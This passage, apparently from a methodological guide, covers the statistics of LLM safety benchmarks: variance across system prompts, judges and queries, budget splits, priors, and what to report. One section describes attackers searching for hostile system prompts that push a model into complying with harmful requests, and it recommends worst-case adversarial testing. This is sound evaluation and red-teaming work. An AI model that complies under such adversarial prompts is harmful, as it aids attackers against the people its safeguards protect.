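In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) found the same pattern in a larger safety test. Zhang collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the same answers under 12 versions of the judge's instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, but it was the highest of the six under every version. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, averaged 0.89, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

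The published rates give a relative ICC of 0.85 and an absolute ICC of 0.72. With only GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, whose average rates were between 10% and 16%, these fall to 0.74 and 0.20. For those three models, the rate depended more on the judge's instructions than on which model had answered. GLM-5 and Sonnet switched order in the ranking under two of the 12 versions of the instructions.

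Even MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model was less certain than Zhang suggests by calling it stable. When the analysis resampled the queries, MiniMax was safer than GPT-4.1 under some instructions and less safe under others in 51.5% of the resamples. Both models had such low rates that a few labels could change their order.

More generally, rankings become unreliable when all the models are near 0% or 100%. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the reliability of a test at a particular ability level $\theta$:

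$$\rho(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{I(\theta)\,\sigma_p^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between models in log-odds, and $I(\theta)$, the information in the test, is the sum of $P(1-P)$ over the queries. With 400 equally difficult queries and models whose log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, a failure rate of about 10% gives an information of 36 and a reliability of 0.89. A failure rate of about 1% gives an information of just under 4 and a reliability of zero. Reliability drops because there are few failures to count, and a change of system prompt would add to this loss.

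### Regression to the mean

A model that stands out under one system prompt will usually stand out less under another. Part of its lead comes from an effect specific to that prompt, or from luck, and neither carries over. On average, the part that does carry over is

$$\text{expected deviation under a new prompt} = \mathrm{ICC} \times \text{observed deviation}$$

where both deviations are from the average of the models under the same prompt, and the ICC is the relative one. Among the 13 models, about 94% of a model's deviation in refusal criterion would carry over to a new condition. Among models with a third of that spread, about 65% would. So a developer whose model beats the average of its close rivals by 10 points should expect a lead of about 6.5 points under a different prompt, if the failure rates have the same ICC.

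The same thing happens when a developer chooses the best of several system prompts. Suppose the invented model's developer tries five prompts, each on the same 50 queries with one answer per query. On average, the best prompt will show a failure rate of about 4%, compared with 10% across all prompts. With so few queries, only about two thirds of the apparent variance between prompts is real, so the best prompt's long-run rate is about 6%. The developer has found a better prompt, but publishing the 4% figure would exaggerate the improvement. Rerunning the chosen prompt on new queries would remove this bias.

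Hierarchical models make this correction through partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues, who use such models, warn that "flat" models, which ignore how the data are grouped, tend to overestimate effects and lead to overconfident conclusions about future data.

### What averaging over prompts can and can't do

A tester can make a ranking more dependable by scoring every model under several system prompts and averaging. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed to predict how lengthening a test improves it, gives the reliability of an average over $k$ prompts:

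$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If the relative ICC is 0.65 under one prompt, averaging over three prompts raises it to 0.85, and averaging over five raises it to 0.90. The denominator has the same form as the design effect, but here the correlation helps the tester. Answers that share a system prompt add less information about the average over prompts because they repeat the same prompt effect, whereas scores that share a model repeat that model's own tendency, which the ranking is supposed to measure.

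The formula assumes that every added prompt is as informative as the others, which is unlikely for five paraphrases of one sentence.

Also, $\rho_k$ measures the reliability of the models' average standing over many prompts, but an operator cares about their standing under one particular prompt. Even if a tester averaged over unlimited prompts, the correlation between those averages and the models' scores under a single new prompt could not exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.80 in this example. About 20% of pairs would still be in the wrong order under the new prompt, compared with 28% if the tester had used only one prompt. An operator choosing between two similar models therefore has good reason to test both under the prompt they intend to use.

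### When the new prompt is unlike the tested ones

All these calculations assume that the new system prompt is exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that it could just as well have been in the sample. Messing sets the same condition for wording variants. Exchangeable prompts can still differ widely in their effects.

Amazon Nova Pro's results in RefusalBench show what can happen when the assumption fails. Under four of the five conditions, the model refused almost nothing. A 95% prediction interval based on those four would have an upper limit of about 1% to 3%, depending on whether the calculation uses percentages or log-odds. Under the fifth condition, its refusal rate was 86.7%. Only the fifth prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt, and anyone reading it would have seen that, so the miss doesn't reflect a flaw in the statistics.

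Operators' prompts can be unusual in many less obvious ways. A fiction-writing service might instruct the model to stay in character as a criminal, and a medical service might tell it that every user is a doctor. Either instruction could change how the model interprets a harmful request, and a pilot that used only office-assistant and customer-service prompts would not measure that effect. The prediction interval would then be too narrow, and the pilot's data would not reveal the problem.

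Hostile prompts break the assumption in another way, because an attacker who controls the system prompt keeps changing it until the model complies, rather than drawing one at random. In the invented example, the expected failure rate is about 36% under the worst of 1,000 random prompts and about 56% under the worst of a million. An attacker who understands the model may need only a few attempts to find a prompt with a higher failure rate than that. The bell curve describes how ordinary prompts vary, so its far end is not an estimate of the failure rate that a deliberate search could reach.

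Mixing hostile prompts into the sample doesn't solve this. Suppose one prompt in 20 is hostile and raises the invented model's failure rate to 90%. The average rate becomes 14%, and the system-prompt ICC rises from 0.02 to about 0.27. An interval of two standard deviations around the new average would run from below zero to about 50%, which is far too wide for ordinary operators and still excludes the 90% rate under hostile prompts. A pilot with five random prompts would have a 77% chance of including no hostile prompt, and the tester would then unknowingly leave out the hostile prompts and report the ordinary ICC.

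### Grouping prompts by type

Testers can relax the assumption by sorting system prompts into types and treating them as exchangeable only within a type. The prompt's effect then has two parts, one for its type $t$ and one for the individual prompt:

$$a_s = g_t + w_s$$

If an operator's prompt belongs to a type that the tester has covered well, the type's effect is known and only the variance of $w_s$ remains. If it belongs to a new type, the variance of $g_t$ also counts. The tester can estimate that variance only by comparing types, and a hundred customer-service prompts count as just one type.

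This helps more when the types predict behaviour well. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, knowing a prompt's family and clarity lowers the standard deviation of the refusal criterion from about 0.16 to 0.13. For an average model, that narrows the predicted range for the share of unsafe requests refused from 67–86% to 69–84%. The gain is small, but the remaining variation includes noise and effects that differ between models, which labelling the prompts can't remove.

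The type of prompt may matter more for the order of the models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how eleven leading models react when a user pushes back against their answer, using about 760,000 controlled trials in the whole study. Some messages asserted the opposite answer, while others questioned the model's answer without offering another. The model rankings for the two types were almost unrelated. These were user messages and not system prompts, but a ranking averaged over both types would have described neither well. The two rankings were more similar when the models could answer only yes or no, so the answer format also affected how well the order carried over.

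Different kinds of safety test can disagree as much as different kinds of message. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked 12 models. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree, was 0.10, lower than the average of 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. Noise explains some of the disagreement, since three of the benchmarks used only 50 samples per model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the generalizability coefficient also depended on the choice of tests. It rose from 0.251 to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, though the confidence interval still included zero. A model ICC from one safety test therefore applies only to that test, even if the tester used a wide range of system prompts.

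A tester can check whether scores carry over between types of system prompt by leaving out one type, predicting its results from the others and comparing the prediction with the actual results. If the 95% prediction intervals miss the actual results much more often than one time in 20, the types differ too much for results on some to predict results on another, and an operator with a new type of prompt needs a new test.

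Hostile system prompts need a separate test, in which the tester searches for the prompt that causes the most failures. The tester reports the highest failure rate found, rather than an average and a standard error, along with how many prompts they tried and how they chose them. That rate is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, because a longer or cleverer search might find a worse prompt. The tester should also rerun the prompt with the highest rate on new queries, since the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high.

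## How many system prompts, queries and repeats does a test need?

Once a pilot has estimated the variance components, a tester can calculate the standard error of a planned test before paying for it. Take the invented model from earlier, with components of 0.0018 for the system prompt, 0.045 for the query, 0.018 for their interaction and 0.0252 for repeats. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 model calls and every query runs under every system prompt. The table gives the standard error in percentage points:

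| System prompts × queries × repeats | Score for new prompts and new queries | Score for new prompts and these queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 × 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 × 1,000 × 1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 × 600 × 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 × 300 × 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 × 100 × 1 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 × 30 × 1 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Most published safety tests resemble the top row. Dropping the two extra repeats and using those calls for two more system prompts reduces the error from 4.3 to 2.6 points. With 30 or more prompts, the error for new queries rises again because the test has too few queries.

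### The best split

With one repeat and a budget of $N$ calls, the number of queries is $N/S$, and the variance of the score becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{S\,\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{sq}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{N}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $S$. The first falls as $S$ grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{N\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_q^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{3{,}000 \times 0.0018}{0.045}} \approx 11$$

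Eleven prompts and about 273 queries give a standard error of 1.85 points. The exact number of prompts matters little, since any number from 5 to 20 gives a standard error within 15% of that.

Repeats don't help here, because the repeat noise contributes $\sigma_e^2/N$ however the tester divides the calls, and each repeat uses a call that could have tested a new prompt-query pair.

Even with the best split of the budget, the standard error shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of calls. Halving it takes about 16 times as many calls, because it requires about four times as many prompts and four times as many queries.

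Testers can reduce the number of calls they need by running each query under only some of the system prompts. Suppose they have 1,000 queries and 30 system prompts, and run each query under three of the prompts, with 100 queries per prompt. That is still 3,000 calls, but the standard error falls to 1.1 points. A method called PromptEval does something similar with variations in prompt wording. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, PromptEval recovered the spread of MMLU scores across 100 prompt templates with only as many calls as it would take to test two. But different prompts get different queries, so testers need a statistical model to compare the prompts fairly. Someone also has to write the extra prompts and queries.

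### What the score is for

If the score only needs to describe a fixed set of queries, as with the benchmark accuracy that Keller and colleagues define, the query term drops out. The right-hand column of the table then applies, and more prompts are always better. Thirty prompts and 100 queries give an error of 0.9 points. A fixed benchmark of 1,000 queries can reach the same error with 3,000 calls if each query runs under three of 30 prompts.

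An operator who only needs a score for one particular system prompt should instead use every run for a different query. With 3,000 different queries, the standard error under that prompt is about 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 queries run three times each.

### Do such projections hold up?

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared projections with measured errors on a capability test. They studied two ways for a model to search the web before it answers a question, and estimated the difference in answer quality. Three designs each used about 34 million tokens:

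| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Measured standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Variance components from an earlier pilot with 96 questions predicted all three errors to within 4%. A simpler forecast, which assumed that the pilot's error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, did just as well.

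Two designs can use the same number of tokens and still differ in cost. The design with the most questions needed 5,435 search requests, while the one with five answers per run needed 2,128. Ning and colleagues couldn't establish which of the two was more efficient per dollar. A safety test of an agent that uses paid tools could have the same problem.

Messing simulated three ways of dividing the same budget of model calls on MMLU, with a pool of 200 questions. The first used a single wording and three repeats, which wasted two thirds of the calls. The second used a single wording without extra repeats, and stopped improving when it ran out of questions. The third used the variance components to divide the calls. It also added questions first, but then added other wordings, which roughly halved the error compared with the usual single-wording test. Its 95% intervals were slightly too wide,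 containing the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, while the single-wording intervals contained it 91% to 93% of the time.

The gain on MMLU depends on the pool of questions running out. A tester who could keep adding new questions would have less reason to start varying the wording so early, because wording had only a small effect on MMLU scores.

### Judges and the price of precision

On the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing's design with three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, using nine times as many judge calls. The full design, with three judges, five wordings and eight repeats, uses 120 times as many calls as the single-judge test but lowers the error by only about another 5% (3% in the April version of the paper).

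The extra spending reduces the error so little because the full design still has only three judges. Based on the published variance shares, six judges with three wordings would reduce the error by roughly another fifth, at 18 times the original cost. This estimate is rough because the variance between judges was estimated from only three.

The best plan also depends on whether the judges are fixed or random. In the April version, Messing treated the three judges as fixed and recommended adding answers, since doubling the answers would cut the variance by 38.7%. In the current version, Messing treats the judges as a sample of possible judges and recommends adding judges first and answers second. A company that will always use the same three judges can follow the April advice, but anyone who wants a score that would hold with other judges should follow the current advice.

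### Why more data can make an error bar worse

In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, the usual interval's coverage fell to 78% because extra matches narrow the interval around the result for one judge and one wording. When he added the variance between judges and wordings, the interval contained the overall average at least 95% of the time at every sample size. This interval was somewhat too wide for this comparison because it also allows for judges and wordings outside the experiment.

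Developers can also exploit the remaining noise. Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the best score. Messing estimated how many rating points a developer could gain this way from noise alone. With a median of 163 human votes per model, the gain would be 45 points, and with 3,464 votes it would be 10. With one AI judge and one wording instead of human voters, the same increase in matches would reduce the gain only from 56 points to 41. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would reduce it to 7 at the larger number of matches.

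### How well can a few system prompts measure the spread?

All these plans rely on the estimated variance between system prompts, which is usually the hardest component to measure. If the prompts' effects follow a bell curve and each prompt's failure rate is nearly exact, then

$$\frac{(S-1)\,s^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is then:

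| System prompts in the pilot | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.76 × estimate | 1.46 × estimate |
| 50 | 0.84 × estimate | 1.25 × estimate |

In practice these intervals are somewhat wider, because the measured rate under each prompt also contains noise.

For a minimal pilot of wording variants, Messing recommends at least 30 queries, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls. His simulations show that three wordings are enough to keep the average bias in the estimate below 4%, but the estimate from any one pilot can still be far off. For the invented model, a pilot of this size with three system prompts would estimate the variance between prompts with a standard error about 1.4 times the true value. Spreading the same 450 calls over 15 prompts,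 15 queries and two repeats would lower the standard error to about 0.8 times the true value, which is much better but still poor.

A bad estimate from a pilot affects the error bar more than the quality of the design. Suppose a pilot with five prompts leads a tester to choose 11 prompts, but the true standard deviation between prompts is 2.9 times the estimate. The best design would have used about 31 prompts and had a standard error of 3.1 points, while the chosen design has a standard error of 3.9, about a quarter more. But the tester expected 1.85, so an error bar based on the pilot would be less than half as wide as it should be. Estimating the variance components again from the main test can correct this.

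Messing found something similar when he simulated planning a test of one model with another model's variance components. The projected errors were off by 55% to 59% in one direction and 127% to 154% in the other. Even so, the change ranked as most useful was the wrong one in only 9% to 13% of cases.

Using only a few repeats has the same weakness. On the same 48 questions, Ning and colleagues attributed 69.5% of the variance in single results to questions and 16.5% to search runs when they used two runs per question. With five runs, the shares were 31.6% and 55.0%. They therefore advise using more than two runs in the pilot to predict the effect of adding runs.

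The standard error changes little near the optimum, so it makes sense to use more system prompts than the formula suggests. With 20 prompts and 150 queries, the invented model's score has a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 1.85, but the test better estimates how much the score varies between prompts, which matters more to an operator with a new prompt.

### Borrowing information from earlier tests

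A tester who can test only a few system prompts can add information through a Bayesian prior. For the spread between groups, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior, which is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. This makes small spreads more plausible than large ones and nearly rules out very large ones.

How much the prior matters depends on its scale. Suppose a pilot with five prompts gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The table shows the 95% interval for the true value under different priors:

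| Prior for the spread | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| None (the chi-squared method) | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| All values equally plausible | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The half-normal prior with scale 0.5 removes the least plausible high values. With scale 0.1, the prior outweighs the data so strongly that the interval excludes the pilot's estimate. Luettgau and colleagues used a scale of 0.1 for the differences between coding and reasoning, but it would be a bad default for five system prompts.

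A tester who bases a prior on earlier evidence assumes that the new prompts vary about as much as the earlier ones. Results from paraphrases of one sentence would justify a narrow prior, but that prior would be wrong for operators' prompts. Luettgau and colleagues answer the common complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that others can criticize a stated assumption. They also argue that treating all values as equally likely is often unreasonable, since testers usually know something from similar models or tests.

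One recommended step is a prior predictive check, in which the tester simulates results from the prior alone and checks whether they look realistic. With a typical failure rate of 10% and a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on the spread between system prompts, the simulated prompts would almost never produce a failure rate of 20%. A tester who has seen a system prompt double a model's failure rate would therefore reject that prior before running the test.

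### When repeats are worth paying for

Repeating each query usually adds little precision to an average over many queries. *GYROval* describes an earlier analysis in which going from one to 20 repeats raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Ning and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero for the final answers. Disagreement between repeated answers fell from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of their comparison stayed almost the same (2.36 points before and 2.38 after).

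Repeats are more useful when two similar models answer the same fixed set of queries. Sampling noise dominated in Wang's comparison of two training runs, so averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the total standard error by about three quarters. A developer who wants to know whether a small change to training made a model safer may be making this kind of comparison.

Repeats can also make sense when new queries are expensive, for example because an expert has to write and check each one. If a new query costs $c_q$, each answer costs $c_a$ and there is only one system prompt, the best number of repeats is

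$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_{sq}^2} \times \frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

For the invented model, the first fraction is 0.4. If obtaining a query takes as many resources as generating 100 answers, the best number of answers per query is about six. When the score should also hold for other system prompts, running an existing query under a new prompt is better than repeating it under the old one, as long as the new prompt is easy to obtain.

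The strongest case for repeats is a claim about rare failures on particular queries. If a query fails with probability $P$, the number of repeats needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$R = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{3}{P}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a query that fails 1% of the time, a test needs 299 repeats. Checking ten queries this way takes about 3,000 calls, and checking 1,000 takes about 300,000. A claim such as "the model never gives instructions for this weapon" needs this kind of test, because we can learn almost nothing about one query from an average over many.

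Testers who can't run that many repeats for every query could first sample a few answers to each, then concentrate on the queries with mixed labels. They should also include queries where a failure would be especially serious, even if none has appeared, because the first few answers will miss most queries that fail only 1% of the time. The repeats should cover several system prompts. Three hundred answers spread over 30 prompts are at least as likely to reveal a failure as 300 answers under one prompt chosen at random, and they can show which prompts make failures more common.

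### What to publish

Developers often publish an error bar without making clear which sources of variance it includes. Messing notes that OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling the attempts at each problem, which leaves out variance from the choice of problems, and that OpenAI warns this can make the intervals too narrow. He advises readers to treat any interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Testers can prevent this confusion by stating whether the interval is for the tested prompts and queries or for others like them.

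A report on a safety score should include the variance components and the number of prompts, queries and repeats behind them, so that readers can recalculate the error for their own purpose. It should also give an interval for each component. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculates these intervals by resampling its combinations of model and prompt 2,000 times. With only five system prompts, resampling tends to make the intervals too narrow, since it can't produce a prompt more extreme than those in the test. The chi-squared interval or a Bayesian model with a stated prior is safer in that case.

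Readers also need the full text of every system prompt, an explanation of how the tester chose them and the failure rate under each one. Without these, an operator can't judge whether the sample includes a prompt like their own. If some prompts are confidential, the tester can describe their purpose and any instructions about refusing. Messing advises reporting the model version, the temperature and the largest source of variance as well. A safety test report should also identify the judges and include their instructions.

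Finally, testers should report a prediction interval for a new system prompt alongside the average. Suppose the invented model is tested with 10 prompts and 300 queries, and the results match its true values. The tester could report that the model fails on 10% of harmful requests on average, with a standard error of 1.9 points, and that its failure rate under a new prompt of the same kind would probably be between 3% and 27%. A tester who used only one system prompt should report the score for that prompt and state that the test cannot estimate how much the score would change under another.
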